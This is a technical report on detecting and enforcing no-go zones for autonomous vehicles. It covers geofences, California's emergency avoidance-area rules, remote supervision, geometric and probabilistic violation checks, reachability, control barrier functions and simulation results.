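# No-Go Zones for Autonomous Vehicles: Detecting Violations, Alerting Human Supervisors and Assigning Responsibility

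## Background: no-go zones, geofences and human supervisors

A no-go zone is an area that an autonomous vehicle must not enter. Some are permanent, such as a restricted military site, and others last an hour or two, such as the street outside a burning building. A human driver who meets fire engines across the road can usually work out what to do, but a driverless vehicle needs another way to identify the closure. Its operator stores the zones' boundaries in software, checks the vehicle's position and route against them, and keeps remote staff on duty for cases the software cannot settle.

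In a hypothetical case, a restaurant catches fire on the 400 block of Alder Street at 6:30 one evening, and the fire captain closes the block. A dispatcher asks a robotaxi company to keep its cars out for two hours. An employee finds the block on a digital map, draws a shape around it and sends the shape to the whole fleet. One car is a quarter of a mile away with a passenger aboard, and its route runs down Alder. The onboard software finds that the route overlaps the shape and computes a detour along Third Avenue.

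Meanwhile the fire crew has run a hose round the corner to a hydrant on Third, and a police officer has put out four cones there. Nobody has told the dispatcher. The car stops at the cones and sends a remote worker a question about which lane they close. The worker judges from the camera images that the left lane is open and replies that it is. The car drives down the left lane and over the hose.

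Responsibility for the hose could fall on several parties. The dispatcher's message named one block when the crew was using part of another. The company's employee drew the no-go zone no wider than the block named in the message. The remote worker gave the software a wrong answer, and the software acted on it. In California, a police officer who saw a traffic violation in these events could issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, but the notice carries no specified penalty, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

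### Geofences, design domains and safe stops

A geofence is a boundary, stored in software as coordinates, that a vehicle must stay inside or outside. A keep-in geofence surrounds the area where the vehicle may drive, while a keep-out geofence, like the one around Alder Street, surrounds an area it may not enter. Engineers take much of the vocabulary in this field from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International. Its examples include a driverless car that works within a "geo-fenced" city centre and a truck that carries parts from a geo-fenced sea port along a set route to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Both examples use keep-in geofences.

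An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. SAE International grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and only systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as ADSs. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must handle its own failures. Level 4 systems work only under stated conditions, a limit that Level 5 removes. A robotaxi that serves one city with nobody at the wheel is a Level 4 vehicle.

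The stated conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD): the places, weather, hours and types of road for which the designers built the system. A keep-in geofence often marks the geographical part of it. A no-go zone can lie inside the ODD, because somebody may forbid the system to enter a place it can handle. Alder Street lay inside the robotaxi's ODD before the fire, and its surface and lane markings are the same afterwards. One of SAE International's examples of a car that needs remote help is a car that meets unannounced roadworks within its ODD. A manufacturer could write "no active fire scenes" into the ODD, but the car would still have to find out that it was approaching one.

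When a trip cannot or should not continue, the ADS brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. *Order to Adopt*, the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, defines it almost identically. Neither definition depends on where the vehicle stops, and SAE International allows for a stop in the vehicle's current path of travel. A vehicle can violate a no-go zone by entering it or by staying after an instruction to leave. A robotaxi that stops in the middle of the 400 block may therefore be in a minimal risk condition and also be violating the zone.

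In *ADS* (2026), a proposal to amend the draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, SAE pointed to a related gap. The draft does not require a manufacturer to report a vehicle that reaches the stopped state (which the draft calls a "mitigated risk condition") in an unsafe place, and it does not define an unsafe place. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it becomes a regulation unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months.

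### Stored, sent and marked zones

A stored zone is in the vehicle's map before the trip begins, so the company's staff can draw it carefully and test it in advance. But it can be out of date, and the map may still show a street that closed yesterday as open.

A sent zone is a no-go zone that reaches the vehicle while it is driving. California law calls one kind an avoidance area. An emergency official identifies the area in an "emergency geofencing message", and the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes of receiving the message. The message must give an initial duration but need not give an exact boundary. Under section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, in FindLaw's text, the official may identify the area by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other reasonable means. If the official sends "the 400 block of Alder", a person or program at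 the company has to decide whether the block includes the intersections at each end, whether to leave a margin for parked fire engines, and how to treat the alley behind. An employee would make these decisions without seeing the fire, and the official cannot see the company's map. Vehicles may have to leave a sent zone as well as avoid it, because some may already be inside when it is created.

A marked zone exists only on the road, as cones, signs, tape or an officer's raised hand. It has no coordinates, so it is not a geofence. A car that compares its position with the boundaries it has stored or been sent, however precisely, will find no conflict as it drives between the cones. Freeway construction zones, some of which robotaxis have entered, rely heavily on such markings.

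How a car learns of a zone also affects which part of its system must respond. The car can avoid a stored or sent zone mostly through route planning, before it nears the boundary. SAE International excludes the choice of destinations and waypoints from the driving task. If a zone is marked with cones, the car has to detect and classify them as it drives.

A marked zone becomes a geofence when a person, or cameras and onboard software, work out where the cones stand and which side of them is off limits, and enter the result as positions on a map. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a robotaxi that meets an unusual arrangement of cones and sends a remote worker a question about which lane they close. The worker can watch live camera feeds, rewind the recordings and view a three-dimensional picture of the scene, and may mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or propose a path.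 The new boundary helps other cars only if the company shares it with them.

Operators can also map street conditions over larger areas. After a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo (2026) told the state's Public Utilities Commission that it now had a system for marking the region of a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests for help. Cars may drive in that region, so it is not a no-go zone, but marking either one means converting conditions on the street into coordinates for the software.

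### In, on and out of the loop

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) defines the usual terms for human supervision, which come from debates about weapons. With a human in the loop, the system acts only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself, but a human can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. The terms also apply to vehicles if the action is entering a street rather than firing at a target.

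Firlej and Taeihagh also describe a weapon whose operator may veto an attack but has very little time to do so, and they ask whether a human really controls it. The same doubt applies to a supervised car. If a supervisor needs five seconds to make sense of the camera pictures, a car going 30 miles an hour travels about 67 metres in that time.

Remote supervisors do two different jobs. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or new goals while the ADS continues driving. SAE International defines the assistant's job as responding when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. The California DMV defines it slightly more broadly, so that the assistant may also alert the ADS that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition, which amounts to a power to intervene.

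Waymo states in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle; they answer requests, and the ADS can reject their advice. In February 2026 about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Such an assistant is on the loop only in a limited sense, perhaps able to help once something draws attention to the car. Other people may do the monitoring. Since July 2026 section 38751 has required manufacturers to monitor the status of each driverless vehicle on public roads continuously, and to staff an emergency telephone line with people who have situational awareness of all of these vehicles.

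Not everyone accepts the line between assisting and driving. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo's assistants are remote drivers "in a very real sense", if not full teleoperators. The Office of Senator Markey, which questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026, treats the ADS as responsible for driving and the staff as a source of approvals and clarifications. "Responsible" here means that the ADS does the driving, and leaves open who pays for any damage. The draft United Nations regulation refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one, remote termination, according to *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a proposal to the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe.

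The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe single decisions better than they describe people or vehicles. Waymo's cars, for example, treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car first asks a remote assistant for confirmation. Waymo told the commission that the cars wait until an assistant has dealt with the request. The wait is usually short, but during the San Francisco power cut, requests rose well above normal at about five in the afternoon, replies slowed, and some cars stood at the intersections, adding to the congestion.

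Waymo describes its assistants as advisers, which is fair as far as steering goes. But those cars would not cross until a human answered, and a person whose answer the system needs before it acts is in the loop. For that one decision, the assistant was in the loop rather than on it until they replied. If the car would have moved without a reply, the assistant would have stayed on the loop. This is often the case, since Waymo reports that the software keeps using whatever information it has while it waits, and that the scene may clear in the meantime.

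Putting a human in the loop also does not guarantee that the human will exercise judgment. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation to talks on autonomous weapons, which observed that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little judgment. A remote assistant with a long queue of near-identical requests could easily start responding reflexively too.

### Unknown, undetected or misjudged

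A vehicle can end up in a no-go zone because the zone was unknown, meaning that no usable record or sign of it had reached the vehicle. If the officer had not yet put out the cones on Third Avenue, the robotaxi would have had no information about the closure. Better sensors or supervisors would not have helped, and the fix would have had to come from the people who report closures and pass them on.

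A zone may also be known but undetected. The information is available, but the vehicle fails to register the conflict, perhaps because its estimate of its own position is several metres off, or because its software classifies cones in full view of the cameras as debris. Whether a zone counts as unknown or undetected depends on whose knowledge is meant. Suppose a transmission fails and the geofence around Alder Street never leaves the company's server. The car has no record of the zone, so an engineer will look for the fault in the communications rather than the sensors, but anyone assigning responsibility will notice that the company knew about the zone.

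Making the check more sensitive can cause false alarms. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign just after its ADS shut down. According to the California State Assembly, federal investigators found that a diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding discrepancy for a mismatch in the car's location.

In other cases the vehicle detects the conflict, but a person or the software misjudges it. SAE International describes a correct judgment, in which a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a remote assistant sees in the camera images that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The worker who answered the question about Third Avenue had the same job but gave the wrong answer. Judgments can also be too cautious, as when a car sits in front of an open lane. Crossing a boundary is not always a mistake. Waymo's cars ordinarily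 keep off private driveways, but the company describes a car on a blocked, narrow street using one, with guidance from a remote worker, to make room for a truck.

Where supervisors only answer requests, a remote human normally has a chance to help with only one of the three failures, misjudgment. Escalation, which means passing a suspected violation to a human for judgment, starts when the vehicle detects a problem. A car that had missed the cones on Third Avenue altogether would have driven over the hose without asking a supervisor for help.

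## Theory: how a vehicle can know it is entering a forbidden area

A vehicle can check whether it is inside a geofence with a few lines of arithmetic that compare its position fix with the coordinates of the fence's corners. It is harder to account for the vehicle's movement between fixes, the error in each fix, and the distance the vehicle needs to stop.

### Inside, outside and across

Suppose the dispatcher had known about the hose, and the company's employee had drawn an L-shaped zone over the 400 block of Alder Street and part of Third Avenue. The software converts latitude and longitude into metres east and north of the zone's south-west corner. The corners, in order, are A (0, 0), B (120, 0), C (120, 60), D (100, 60), E (100, 20) and F (0, 20). Alder is the 20 m wide strip along the bottom, and Third is the arm running north from its eastern end.

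The usual point-in-polygon test is ray casting, which Balachandran, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *A Geofence Violation Prevention Mechanism for Small UAS*, describe for small drones. The software draws a ray from the vehicle's position to infinity and counts the edges it crosses. An odd count means inside and an even count means outside. For a car at (50, 10) and a ray pointing due east, the steps are:

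1. Discard AB, CD and EF, which run parallel to the ray.
2. Keep the edges whose two ends lie on opposite sides of the line 10 m north. BC and FA qualify. DE starts 20 m north, so it does not.
3. Keep only crossings east of the car. BC crosses at 120 m east and counts, while FA lies behind the car.
4. The count is one, which is odd, so the car is inside.

For a point at (50, 40), the ray crosses both DE and BC. The count is two, so the point is outside, in the notch of the L where the buildings stand. The ray at height y meets a slanted edge from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂) at x = x₁ + (y − y₁)(x₂ − x₁)/(y₂ − y₁). If the ray passes exactly through a corner, the software may count that corner twice. A common rule to prevent this is to count an edge only if one end is strictly above the ray and the other is on or below it.

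The test checks only whether the vehicle is inside the zone at the instant of each fix, so it can miss an entry between fixes. If a car crosses the Third Avenue arm from west to east at 13 m/s, two fixes taken two seconds apart could put it at (96, 40) and then (122, 40). Both points are outside the zone, so the test never registers the entry. Nguyen and Krumm (2022), in *Reliable Geofence Activation with Sparse and Sporadic Location Measurements*, show the same failure with phone data. When they thinned one person's track to about one fix a minute, no remaining fix fell inside any of the three geofences of 1.5-mile radius that the person had passed through.

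The line-crossing test closes most of this gap by joining successive fixes with a straight segment and checking whether it crosses each edge of the area. Two segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the line through the other. The segment from (96, 40) to (122, 40) crosses DE at (100, 40) and BC at (120, 40), so there is one entry and one exit.

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, wrote such a test for an unmanned helicopter. Their monitor finds where the line through the last two positions crosses the line through each edge, then checks that the crossing point lies both between those positions and on the edge itself. The printed code uses strict inequalities, so a path through the exact corner of a fence triggers no alarm. Taken literally, the code would also miss any edge running exactly north–south or east–west, which includes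 every edge of the Alder Street zone. Real coordinates seldom line up so exactly, but a tester who tried only rectangles aligned with the compass would get a confusing result.

The line-crossing test misses a violation if a zone arrives by radio while the car is already inside it, because the car has not crossed the boundary. Only the point test will raise an alarm. A bad position fix can also produce a crossing that never happened. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that flawed position estimates were one reason a helicopter's recorded path repeatedly strayed over its fence. It makes sense to run both tests, using either the car's outline or a slightly enlarged zone, because a point in the middle of the car can be outside the zone while the front bumper is inside it.

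### Position as a region

A satellite receiver works out its position from the travel times of radio signals, which tall buildings block and reflect. What the car has is an estimate with a spread around it, often summarised by a standard deviation, σ. "Inside" then becomes a probability. Nguyen and Krumm compute it by integrating the probability distribution of the position over the zone:

p = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over every point x in the zone.

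Near a long straight boundary, if position errors are normally distributed, the probability p that the vehicle is inside the zone depends only on its estimated distance from the line divided by σ, the standard deviation of the error. If σ is 2 m, a car whose estimated position is on the line has a 50% chance of being inside. The chance falls to 16% when the estimate is 2 m outside the line and to 2% at 4 m.

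Someone then has to choose the probability at which the alarm sounds. Nguyen and Krumm, whose application was sending advertisements to phones, derive this threshold from a table of payoffs for acting or waiting when the person is inside or outside the area. If correct decisions carry no penalty, their rule is to act when p, the probability that the person is inside, exceeds F/(F + M), where F is the penalty for a false alarm and M the penalty for a missed entry. An operator who considers a missed entry 99 times as bad as a false alarm should set the threshold at 1%.

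The table below shows the effect on two cars, one actually 1 m inside the zone and the other 5 m outside it. The figures are for a single check with σ = 2 m.

| Alarm sounds when p exceeds | Chance of missing the car 1 m inside | Chance of a false alarm for the car 5 m outside |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 4% | 11% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 43% |

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, and a supervisor may have to review the false alarms. A better position estimate reduces both. With σ at 1 m and the threshold at 10%, the chance of a miss falls to about 1% and the chance of a false alarm to about 1 in 10,000. Close to a cut-off, the odds of detection are still close to 50/50. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) gives a chance of about 47% of detecting a conflict due exactly at the limit of the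 look-ahead time, for aircraft with a position error of 30 m.

These calculations assume that σ matches the real size of the position errors, which may not be true in cities. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels*, drove a test vehicle around Hong Kong and compared its position, estimated from satellites and motion sensors, with a more accurate reference. On a fairly open route, the typical horizontal error was about 8 m. About 79% of the errors were more than three times the estimator's σ, compared with about 0.3% expected under a bell curve. The estimator's σ covered only random scatter, but a slowly changing error, probably from signal delay in the upper atmosphere, had also shifted the position estimates in much the same direction. On a second route, between tall buildings, the typical error was 5 m and the largest was 56 m.

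Aviation engineers deal with this by computing a protection level, a distance that the true error should exceed only with very small probability, even if a satellite is faulty. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the largest error the task can tolerate, the system has to treat the position as unusable. Hu and colleagues aimed for a risk of one in ten million. Whenever their system issued a protection level, the true error was within it, but successive errors were so similar that the two drives provided only a few dozen independent horizontal samples, far too few to confirm such a low risk. Between the tall buildings, the horizontal protection level was below their alert limit of 15 m only 21% of the time.

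Detecting entry into a closed freeway lane requires much more accurate positioning. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), a survey, reports that a mid-size car on a freeway needs sideways accuracy of 0.24 m 95% of the time, with an alert limit of 0.72 m. The survey treats combining satellite data with other sensors as indispensable for autonomous driving. With the errors measured in Hong Kong, a car relying only on satellites and motion sensors could not distinguish a closed lane from the open one beside it.

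### How far ahead to warn

The warning has to come early enough for a moving car to stop before it reaches the boundary. The distance this requires depends on three quantities.

Suppose the estimated distance to the boundary is d. If the position error is at most e, the car may really be e closer, with d − e metres left. It then travels at speed v for a delay t, while the software waits for a fix and reaches a decision and the brakes take hold. This uses up v·t. Braking at a constant deceleration a takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). To stop in time the car needs d − e to be at least v·t + v²/(2a), so the smallest safe warning distance is

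d = e + v·t + v²/(2a).

With e = 2 m, t = 0.5 s and a = 3 m/s², the terms at 13 m/s (29 miles an hour) are 2, 6.5 and 28.2 m, or about 37 m in all. At 29 m/s (65 miles an hour) they are 2, 14.5 and 140.2 m, or about 157 m. The braking distance is about five times as long at slightly more than twice the speed.

The delay matters most when a human supervisor has to decide what the car should do. If the car keeps its speed for five seconds while the supervisor decides, the warning distance increases from 37 m to 95 m at the lower speed and from 157 m to 287 m at the higher one. Braking before contacting the supervisor avoids this increase.

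Balachandran and colleagues give the same formula for drones, with 2σ in place of e and the interval between position updates in place of t. Two standard deviations are a small margin, because even with normally distributed errors the vehicle would be closer to the boundary than the formula allows about one time in 44. A protection level is a better choice for e, but it requires an earlier warning. With the average protection level of 26 m that Hu and colleagues computed between tall buildings, the car travelling at 13 m/s would need a warning 61 m from the boundary.

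The equation can also be solved for speed, which gives the fastest the car may approach from a given distance:

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2a(d − e)).

The limit at 20 m from the boundary is 9 m/s with the original values. Balachandran and colleagues apply this limit to the closing speed, the part of the velocity that points towards the boundary. A car passing alongside the zone has a closing speed of zero, so it can continue.

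A fixed buffer does not account for direction. If the company surrounded the Alder Street zone with a 37 m margin, it would also close intersections that the fire crew does not need. Brogeby and Ebbesson (2026), in *Dynamic Edge-Server Data Processing for Vehicle Geofencing*, give the example of a permitted area made of two squares joined by a narrow path. A fixed margin inside the boundary covers the path, so the vehicle cannot get from one square to the other. Software can use time as well as distance. The aircraft geofence monitor in *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) has settings for closeness to the fence and minimum time to reach it, and takes the receiver's reported accuracy as an input.

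### Reachability

Reachability analysis replaces the single stopping distance with a set of possible futures. The forward reachable set contains every state (position, speed and heading) that the car could be in at some moment up to a time limit T:

R = {ψ(x₀, u, w, t) : 0 ≤ t ≤ T},

where ψ is the solution of the car's equations of motion, x₀ is a possible starting state, u a permitted sequence of controls and w a disturbance such as a slope. If R does not overlap the zone, the car cannot enter it before T.

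Consider a car that is travelling at 13 m/s on a straight road and can brake or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After two seconds it will be between 20 and 32 m ahead of its starting point, or between 18 and 34 m with the 2 m position error included. If the zone begins 36 m ahead, the car cannot reach it in that time. If the zone begins 32 m ahead, the car could enter it, but full braking would stop the car within 30.2 m in the worst case. If the zone begins 25 m ahead, braking alone cannot keep the car out.

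An alarm for every zone the car could enter would sound constantly in a city, since a car can usually turn towards something. It is often more useful to find the states from which entry has become unavoidable, which engineers call the backward reachable tube. Let φ(x) be the distance from the car to the zone, zero on the boundary and negative inside. For each state x, let V(x, T) be the closest approach to the zone before T if the car uses its controls as well as possible. The tube consists of the states where

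V(x, T) ≤ 0.

If a car can only brake in a straight line and T is long enough for it to stop, V is the distance to the zone minus the braking distance given earlier, v²/(2a). The full calculation also includes steering, so it can classify a car as safe if the car is going too fast to stop in time but has room to turn away.

That calculation takes a lot of computing power. Brogeby and Ebbesson describe a geofence that lets the vehicle avoid doing it while driving. A computer works out the tube in advance and stores one bit for each combination of position, speed and heading, and the vehicle only looks up its current state. For about 900 km² between Gothenburg and the nearby town of Alingsås, they estimate that the table would take up 90 GB. They propose sending it to the vehicle in pieces and treat any state whose piece has not arrived as unsafe, which can cause an unnecessary emergency stop.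 Tables prepared in advance suit stored zones better than zones sent to the vehicle. If an avoidance area arrives with California's two-minute deadline, the operator must quickly recalculate part of the table or use a simpler check.

Engineers can seldom compute a reachable set exactly. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) explains that the computed set must therefore be larger than the exact one, so that it contains everything the real system might do. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) starts from upper and lower bounds on each measured quantity, so the set accounts for observation error. The extra size causes some false alarms, but no missed entries into the forbidden area as long as the bounds hold.

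### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function limits what the car may do at each moment, so that it never reaches a state where braking is too late. Let h(x) be positive on the permitted side, zero on the boundary and negative in the zone. The signed distance to the boundary is a natural choice, and Yu and Scheidegger (2025), in *PCARNN–DCBF*, use it for ground vehicles that must stay inside a fence. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state some available control u satisfies

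ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. If the car always uses such a control and starts on the permitted side, it stays there.

The simplest α is a constant κ times h. With κ at 0.2 per second, a car 40 m from the boundary may approach at up to 8 m/s, and a car 10 m away at up to 2 m/s. At the boundary, the permitted approach speed is zero. The software overrides the planner's steering and braking only when they would break the inequality. It then solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest controls that satisfy the inequality, and uses those instead.

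A formula that looks like a barrier function may not work for a particular car. A car approaching as fast as the inequality allows has to slow at a rate of κ·v. With κ at 0.2, that is 2.6 m/s² at 13 m/s, which is within the 3 m/s² of braking assumed earlier. At 29 m/s it is 5.8 m/s², which is more than the brakes can supply, so no available control satisfies the inequality and the guarantee fails. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) calls such a function only a "candidate" until someone has verified the condition for all the states it is meant to cover.

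Ames and colleagues also prove that a valid barrier function drives a system back if noise or modelling errors push it over the boundary. This matters for a car already inside a new zone, where h is negative and the inequality forces h to increase. But straight-line distance ignores the street plan, and the nearest edge of the Alder Street zone may be behind a shop front, so the planner has to supply the route out.

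Computers check the inequality only at intervals, which creates the same problem as the gap between fixes. Yu and Scheidegger note that a system can satisfy a condition at every sample and break it in between. They use a version for successive samples, in which h at the next step must be at least e^(−κΔt) times h now, where Δt is the time between steps and e is about 2.718. When no control satisfies this condition, their controller permits a heavily penalised violation so that it always produces a command. The controller strictly enforces the condition only when the permitted violation is zero.

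### What a guarantee depends on

Every proof of this kind assumes that the zone is correct and up to date. Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd (2021), in *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, point out that a fence drawn too large shuts vehicles out of places they may use, and one drawn too small lets them into places they may not. Even a perfect controller would still enforce a wrong boundary. Yu and Scheidegger list outdated or mismatched maps, drifting position estimates and manipulated satellite signals among the causes of violations.

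The position error must also have a bound. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, observe that the standard barrier condition requires the true state, but most real controllers have only an estimate. They add a term that makes the condition stricter. The vehicle then stays within the original permitted set if the error is small, and within an enlarged set if it is larger. For a no-go zone, the enlarged set means that the vehicle may cross the line by a limited amount. An engineer can use their method to build the controller without knowing how large the error is, but needs a bound on the error to calculate how far over the line the vehicle might go. They also show that the stricter condition is always available when an ordinary barrier function exists, but this result assumes that the controls have no limits, so it does not cover a car, whose braking is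 limited.

The vehicle model must match current conditions. Yu and Scheidegger note that the guarantees of precomputed reachability tables depend on fixed values for mass, road friction and braking. If rain halves the deceleration from 3 to 1.5 m/s², the warning distance at 13 m/s grows from 37 to 65 m, and a car that still uses the dry figure will stop well inside the zone. The model also includes assumptions about other road users. *SanDRA* (2025), which uses reachability to check driving decisions proposed by a language model, guarantees that the vehicle will avoid collisions only while other traffic follows the assumed rules.

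Balachandran and colleagues used a proof assistant (software that checks proofs) to verify that their speed limit keeps a vehicle away from a boundary segment. The proof covers only the case where the time between updates and the position uncertainty are both negligible. Neither is negligible on a real street, so the warning formula includes terms for position error and delay.

### Zones that are not in the data

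All of these methods take the zone as an input, so if nobody has drawn the zone, they give the same results as for an open street. The ray crosses zero edges, and because zero is even, the car is classified as outside. The path between two fixes crosses no edge, and the computed probability of being inside the zone is zero. The distance to the nearest boundary is infinite, or is the distance to some unrelated zone. The reachable set overlaps nothing, and the barrier function never approaches zero.

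In the design by Brogeby and Ebbesson, a vehicle can detect when part of its table has not arrived, and slow down or stop. But if that part arrives intact and was calculated before the fire captain closed the road, it does not include the new no-go zone, and nothing in it gives the vehicle a reason to slow down.

The vehicle then has to get the information from the street, through cameras and other sensors. The software must first detect the cones on Third Avenue and estimate where each one stands. It must then infer that the four cones form a line and that the gaps between them are not openings for cars. Four cones stacked on the back of a utility truck would not mark a closure. The software must also work out which side of the line is closed, which may depend on a sign, a parked fire engine or an officer's gesture. Once it has a polygon, it can use the same tests described in this section,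 with the error in locating the cones added to e.

The warning distance also determines how far away the car must be able to recognise a closure. With the values used above, this is at least 37 m at 13 m/s and 157 m at 29 m/s, plus the distance the car travels while its software interprets the images. At 157 m, a cone 0.7 m tall spans about a quarter of a degree, roughly half the apparent width of the full moon.

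## Simulations and field trials of geofence systems

A geofence controller can fail even if its mathematics is correct, because real cars do not brake and turn exactly as the equations assume and data can arrive late. Researchers have looked for such failures in driving simulators, on emulated mobile networks and in drone flights. The three ground-vehicle tests described here were all simulations.

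### Keeping a car inside a fence

PCARNN–DCBF, which Yu and Scheidegger published in November 2025, is a controller that keeps a car inside a polygon. It adds a better model of the car to the barrier function described earlier. It starts with the bicycle model, a standard simplification that treats the two wheels on each axle as one, and uses neural networks to correct for the tyre and weight effects that model omits. One correction covers how the car moves without control input, and another covers how strongly steering and braking change that motion. Keeping the two corrections separate makes the predicted motion linear in the controls, so the software can quickly find the safe command closest to the planner's.

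The controller also repeatedly predicts where the car will be in 0.3 seconds if the planner's current commands continue. It intervenes if the car would lose more than a set share of its remaining distance to the boundary, and it brakes fully if it finds no safe command.

Yu and Scheidegger tested the controller in CARLA, a driving simulator, on models of an electric Audi e-tron and a petrol Lincoln MKZ. They placed the car at random inside a fence and kept only the starting states from which full braking could stop it in time. They then ran each scenario without the controller, and the car left the fence in 98 of 258 Lincoln scenarios and 145 of 397 Audi scenarios.

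For comparison, the researchers tested the same controller with four other models of the car. Two were bicycle models without learning, one of which (the Ackermann version) accounts for the different angles of the two front wheels in a turn. The third was a neural network that learned the car's motion from data alone. The fourth was a bicycle model with a single learned correction that did not separate the effect of the controls.

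The main measure was a containment score, which falls when the controller intervenes needlessly, fails to intervene, or intervenes and still lets the car out. The paper gives no count of crossings, but its figures put limits on the count for the Lincoln. Let P be the number of unsafe scenarios, T the number of those in which the controller intervened, C the number in which it intervened and kept the car inside, and F the number of needless interventions. The definition of the score then simplifies to

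score = 2C/(T + P + F).

With PCARNN, the Lincoln's best score was 0.922. The controller intervened needlessly in 5% of the 160 safe scenarios, so F is 8. P is 98, and T must lie between C and 98. Only values of C from 91 to 94 fit, so the car left the fence in four to seven scenarios. The table applies the same calculation to the best version of each model. The calculation assumes each scenario counts once, as the published rates suggest.

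| Model of the Lincoln | Score | Needless interventions in 160 safe scenarios | Crossings in 98 unsafe scenarios | Median closest distance to the fence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCARNN | 0.922 | 8 | 4–7 | 0.36 m |
| Bicycle, Ackermann version | 0.905 | 14 | 3–5 | 1.00 m |
| Plain bicycle | 0.832 | 7 | 14–23 | 0.46 m |
| Neural network alone | 0.771 | 9 | 19–30 | 0.36 m |
| Bicycle with one undivided correction | 0.748 | 10 | 21–33 | 0.34 m |

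The car left the permitted area much less often with PCARNN than with three of the alternatives, but no less often than with the Ackermann model, which uses no machine learning. PCARNN made fewer unnecessary interventions than the Ackermann model and let the car use more of the permitted area. An operator keeping cars away from a fire might accept losing the extra 64 cm. The distances in the table are medians, so they do not measure how far the car went over the line when it crossed.

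On the Audi, the best PCARNN version scored 0.935, with a needless-intervention rate of 6.6%, and the best alternative scored 0.913, with a rate of 6.0%. The same calculation does not work for this car because no whole number of its 252 safe scenarios gives a rate of 6.6%.

In these results the controller could steer as well as brake, but a narrow street may leave it no room to steer. With braking alone, the best PCARNN score with the barrier controller fell sharply, to 0.624 on the Audi and 0.676 on the Lincoln. A cruder method did better by simulating an emergency stop from the car's current state and braking if the car would end up more than half a metre outside. On the Audi, this check scored 0.816 with the plain bicycle model and at most 0.803 with PCARNN. A precomputed reachability table scored 0.727 and intervened needlessly in 28% of safe cases.

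The short preview probably explains much of the drop. A car travelling at 13 m/s covers 3.9 m in 0.3 seconds. In the best-scoring setting, the software intervenes when the car is about to lose more than 45% of its remaining distance to the fence, so a car heading straight for it is within 9 m by then. Stopping in that space requires braking at almost 10 m/s², more than three times the figure used in the warning-distance examples above.

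The simulation also favoured the controller in some ways, because Yu and Scheidegger tuned the simulated tyres and brakes to match the controller's assumptions and left out other traffic and errors in the car's position. They plan to test a physical car on slippery winter roads.

### Loading the fence over a mobile network

The reachability table that did poorly in the braking test also has the practical drawback of being large. Brogeby and Ebbesson tested their scheme for sending it to the vehicle in pieces. The vehicle requests the pieces inside a triangle ahead of it, nearest first, and deletes those that fall well behind. If pieces arrive too slowly, the software lowers the vehicle's speed limit, which reduces the risk of an emergency stop because of missing data.

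The simulated vehicle and the server ran on one computer, with software that imitated a mobile network. It used values measured along a main road between Gothenburg and Borås in Sweden, where bandwidth ranged from 1 to 10 megabits per second and the round-trip delay from 20 to 1,300 milliseconds. One simulated vehicle drove around a quarry at up to 30 km/h and another along a rural road at up to 90 km/h. Each followed a recorded path, with six combinations of triangle shape and piece size.

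A full table for a quarry in northern Sweden takes up about 2 GB, but the vehicle needed only 2 to 11 MB at a time. For an area stretching from Gothenburg to Stockholm, the memory requirement fell from 6.4 TB to about 11 MB. The amount of data the vehicle holds depends on the size of the triangle, so a larger geofence does not increase it.

In exchange, the vehicle depends on the network. The rural table stores 800 bits per square metre, covering ten speeds and twenty headings at each of four grid points. A car travelling at 90 km/h and loading a 100 m wide strip therefore needs 2 megabits of new data per second. At 30 km/h in the quarry, a strip of the same width needs 0.8 megabits per second. Long delays did more harm than low bandwidth. Some settings avoided emergency stops, but only with a delay of about 20 milliseconds, the best value measured on the road.

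When bandwidth, delay and data loss varied as they had on the real road, every setting produced at least one emergency stop. In the quarry under the worst conditions, switching off the automatic speed limit raised the number of stops from nearly 40 to about 600. The thesis gives conflicting figures for the bandwidth needed, from 3 to 20 megabits per second. Brogeby and Ebbesson consider the scheme satisfactory at 30 km/h but do not recommend its current form for fast traffic.

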